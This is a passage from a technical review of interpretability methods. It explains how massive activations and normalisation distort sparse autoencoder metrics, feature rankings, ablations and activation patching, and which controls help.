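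Delisle and Tan argue that massive activations distort both measures. They trained SAEs with different random seeds on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with at most 64 active per token. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to a feature from another run was at least 0.7.

The distortion of explained variance follows from a weighted average. If the first component holds a fraction $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction $U$ is

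$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{first}} + (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $1-w_1$ is only 0.0011. An SAE that leaves 33% of the remaining variance unexplained therefore has a total error of 0.04%.

| Model | Variance in first component | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside first component | All features shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared, with bypass |
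|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

(Llama's top-50 figure was 56% in a second comparison that ranked only 1,500 features.)

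One would expect the features that matter most to a model to reappear in every run. In the first four models in the table, they reappeared less often than average. Delisle and Tan explain this by the many ways to build one large component from several features. Let $v$ be the direction of the first component and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. Two features can combine to give $v$:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\,v \pm \sin\theta\,u, \qquad v = \frac{d_+ + d_-}{2\cos\theta}.$$

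The parts along $u$ cancel, so the choice of $u$ doesn't affect the reconstruction, and each run can end up with a different $u$. The SAE's training objective limits the number of active features but not the size of their weights, so it doesn't favour a single feature along $v$.

The cancellation also makes such features look more important than they are. If the component has size 1,000 and $\theta$ is 80 degrees, deleting both features leaves an error of 1,000, but deleting only one leaves about 2,880. Nearly all of the larger error lies along $u$, a direction with no role in the original vector. A feature can therefore rank near the top because another feature was cancelling part of it.

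Two experiments support this account. Delisle and Tan deleted only the part of each top-50 feature that lay outside the first component. This reproduced at least 88% of the damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B. They also penalized the size of the weights in GPT-2's SAE, a penalty that is larger for a pair of features that cancel than for a single feature along $v$. Sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and reconstruction barely changed. However, 73% of the top 50 still lay partly along the first component, so the penalty made these features reproducible but did not remove them from the ranking.

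### Bypassing the first component

Delisle and Tan's remedy, called bypass, subtracts the first component before training the SAE and adds it back unchanged to the output. Bypass made the top features more reproducible and reduced the error outside that component by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. It also reduced the damage to the model's predictions when the SAE's output replaced its activations, by 44% in Qwen and by at most 11% in the others.

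For an existing SAE, they suggest ranking only the features with less than 1% of their squared length along the first component. This excluded less than 4% of the features, and the runs shared 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50.

The new rankings also selected more useful features, although the success rates were still low. Delisle and Tan edited five features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original top 50, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the simpler correction, it worked 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of the time, respectively.

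Bypass copies the first component without explaining it, so explaining attention sinks would require another method. Among existing SAEs, the total error understated the error outside the first component by a factor of about two in Google's Gemma Scope 2, but by only 2% to 5% in most of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs and Llama Scope's SAEs. OpenAI normalises each vector before the SAE processes it.

### Features that respond to vector length

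*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) addresses a related problem with SAEs, which normally detect a feature by taking the dot product of the residual vector with the feature's direction $w$. If two tokens' vectors point the same way and one is ten times as long, the longer one scores ten times as high. Long vectors can therefore activate features that match them poorly, even though RMSNorm removes their length before the next block processes them.

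They replaced the dot product with

$$|x|^{a}\cos(x, w),$$

apart from a learned scale and bias. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary score, and 0 ignores length. When all features shared one exponent, training settled on about 0.26. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

The main comparison used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 500 million tokens and 65,536 features. Both kinds of SAE explained about 77% of the variance. Naihin and Stambler tested how well the best single feature for a labelled concept predicted that label. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 66.7% with the ordinary score and 81.3% with the cosine score.

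To explain the gap, Naihin and Stambler matched features across the two SAEs that pointed in similar directions and were active on the same tokens. Of the 64,450 active features in the ordinary SAE, 55,789 had no match in the cosine SAE. Among these unmatched features, 86% of activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. Naihin and Stambler call these features "norm-conditioned", but note that the features may also carry information the eight tasks don't measure.

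The label is probably too broad. The cosine SAE also had about 55,000 unmatched features, so the lack of a match is not evidence that a feature tracks length. The 86% describes the whole group, and individual features may behave differently. A language model also judged similar proportions of features interpretable in both SAEs (20.1% and 19.2%). Stronger evidence comes from comparing the SAEs using only their matched features, which shrank the accuracy gap to 2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from features the ordinary SAE had not learned.

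The advantage was smaller in Gemma-2-2B, at 3.4 points, and disappeared in the deeper layers of models with LayerNorm. The ordinary score was 3.5 points better on sentiment, perhaps because length carries useful information there.

It is unclear how much of this is due to massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that tokens with exceptionally long vectors made up only 1% to 3% of the text in the three models they checked, so the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors must be mostly ordinary tokens. Bypass changed accuracy on a similar test by less than one point on average, although the models, datasets and amount of training differed.

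A feature's cosine score also depends on outliers. The score is divided by the length of the whole vector, so a large coordinate lowers the score of every feature that doesn't point along that coordinate, much as RMSNorm weakens a head's readings. This makes the SAE's scores closer to what the model reads, including the interference from outliers.

Length also has some effect on the model's computation. Each block adds its output to the unnormalised vector, so the same output changes the direction of a long vector less than a short one. Naihin and Stambler found that swapping the directions of random pairs of tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. This suggests that length matters little for typical tokens, but random pairs seldom include a token with a massive activation.

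### Edits that change the scale

Ablation removes part of a vector, and activation patching replaces part of it with the corresponding part from another prompt. Both can change every reading in a block by changing the normalisation factor. Suppose a head reads along a direction $w$, and an edit $\delta$ has no component along $w$. Then

$$\frac{\text{reading after the edit}}{\text{reading before the edit}} = \frac{|x|}{|x+\delta|}.$$

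In the earlier example, the ordinary content of a vector had a length of 64. If an analyst patches a single outlier coordinate from 60 to 20, every reading that doesn't use the coordinate rises by 31%. The analyst could see an effect in tests of many different behaviours and wrongly conclude that the coordinate carries the information behind all of them.

Such a change is easy to recognise just before the final normalisation. If the unembedding matrix doesn't read the coordinate, all differences between logits grow by the same 31%, so the top answer stays the same and its probability rises. Edits in earlier layers are harder to diagnose, because a change in one source token's scale can alter which token a head attends to.

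The scale also changes when an edit removes only part of a direction. *Centered Ablation* (2026) gives the formula for subtracting $s$ times a vector's component along a direction $u$. The edit multiplies all readings at right angles to $u$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - s(2-s)\,\kappa^2}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the cosine between $u$ and the vector. With $s = 1$, the edit removes the component, and the rescaling is the same as for deleting an outlier coordinate before RMSNorm. With $s = -1$, it doubles the component, which cuts the other readings almost in half if $\kappa$ is 0.9. Setting $s = 2$ reverses the component's sign and leaves the length unchanged, which makes it a useful test of direction alone.

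This effect can also look like compensation by other parts of the model. Researchers often find that removing a head does less damage than its direct contribution would suggest, which they call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that removing a large contribution shrinks the final vector, so the final normalisation enlarges everything that remains. It notes that earlier work attributed part of self-repair to this rescaling, which requires no response from the other heads.

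For a small edit, the change in a reading is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{|x|}\left[w^\top\delta - (w^\top\hat x)(\hat x^\top\delta)\right],$$

where $\hat x$ is $x$ divided by its length. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the effect of scale. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same property in matrix form: normalisation suppresses small changes along the vector and passes on changes at right angles to it. When an outlier dominates $x$, the vector points almost along that coordinate, so a small edit to the coordinate acts almost entirely through scale.

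### Patches that mix an outlier with content

A patch can cause a larger error if its direction combines an outlier coordinate with a content direction. Suppose two prompts produce vectors that differ only in the outlier coordinate, which is 20 in the first and 60 in the second. Both have a value of 5 along a content direction that some head reads. An analyst replaces the first vector's component along the direction halfway between these two with the second vector's component. Because the outlier coordinates differ by 40, the patch adds 20 to both the outlier coordinate and the content value. The content value becomes 25, although it was 5 for both prompts.

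The patch raises the head's reading after normalisation from 4.77 to 20.2, on the same scale as the earlier example. Copying the second prompt's whole vector would have lowered it to 3.65. The patch makes the subspace look causal by creating a signal that the model didn't produce in either prompt.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the general form of this illusion. One part of the patched direction varies between prompts but has no effect on the output. The other part could affect the output but hardly varies. Patching along their sum transfers the variation from the first part to the second. Outlier coordinates fit the first role well when they vary between tokens but a head's matrices give them no weight.

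Methods that learn which direction to patch could exploit such combinations. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study one such method, distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces the other prompt's answer. On the CausalGym benchmark, the method's median score is two to three times that of copying the whole vector. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the example, the rest of the difference would lower the content value by 20.

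Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed the training target so that the method aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole input, rather than always seeking a larger effect. This removed most of the excess just before the output in 14 models. They attribute most of the excess to the training objective, so outliers are at most part of the explanation. They recommend using the effect of copying the whole vector as the reference. This would still expose the patch in the example, but it can't separate content from scale because a whole vector brings its own normalisation factor.

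### Controls and what they hide

**Freezing the normalisation factor** at each token's original value removes the effect of scale from an ablation or a patch. It also hides real effects that the model produces through scale, such as those of some neurons in GPT-2 Medium. If only the next normalisation step is frozen, the changed length still affects later blocks. Freezing doesn't detect mixed patches either. With freezing, the reading in the example above would rise to 23.9 instead of 20.2.

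Leaving out the first token works only in some models. Delisle and Tan measured how much variance the first component explained before and after excluding the first position.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no beginning-of-sequence token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

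The same exclusion can therefore work or fail in the same model, depending on whether the input begins with the special token. An analyst should check which tokens have the longest vectors before deciding what to exclude. When the exclusion works, it also hides the sink, which determines how much a head reads from the remaining tokens.

**Removing the sink-key direction** from the keys of ordinary tokens shows which of those tokens a head would attend to most without that direction. The unedited head may rank them differently. In the earlier example of two tied tokens, the edited head would attend much more to one of them, although the unedited head attends to both equally.

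**Random edits of equal length** are a common comparison. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes randomly chosen SAE features until their combined vector is about as long as that of the features under study. This controls for the length of the edit, but not for its effect on the normalisation factor. If a vector has an outlier of 60 and other content of length 64, removing the outlier raises the remaining readings by 37%. Adding a random vector of length 60 lowers them by about 17%, because a random vector is nearly at right angles to the original and so makes it longer.

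A more closely matched control keeps the edit's component along the original vector and randomises only the direction of the part at right angles to it, so the edited vector is exactly as long as in the main experiment. But when an outlier dominates the vector, that component is mostly the outlier. Both edits then change the outlier in nearly the same way, so comparing them can't show whether the model reads that coordinate directly.

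**Reporting direction and scale separately** shows whether an edit turned a vector or only changed its length. For a token with a massive activation, however, both measures can hide a large change in the other dimensions. If the outlier is 1,000 and the rest of the vector doubles in length from 64 to 128, the whole vector turns by less than 4 degrees and grows by 0.6%. These changes are small, but the input to every head that ignores the outlier almost doubles. An analyst therefore also needs to report the change within the subspace that the head reads.
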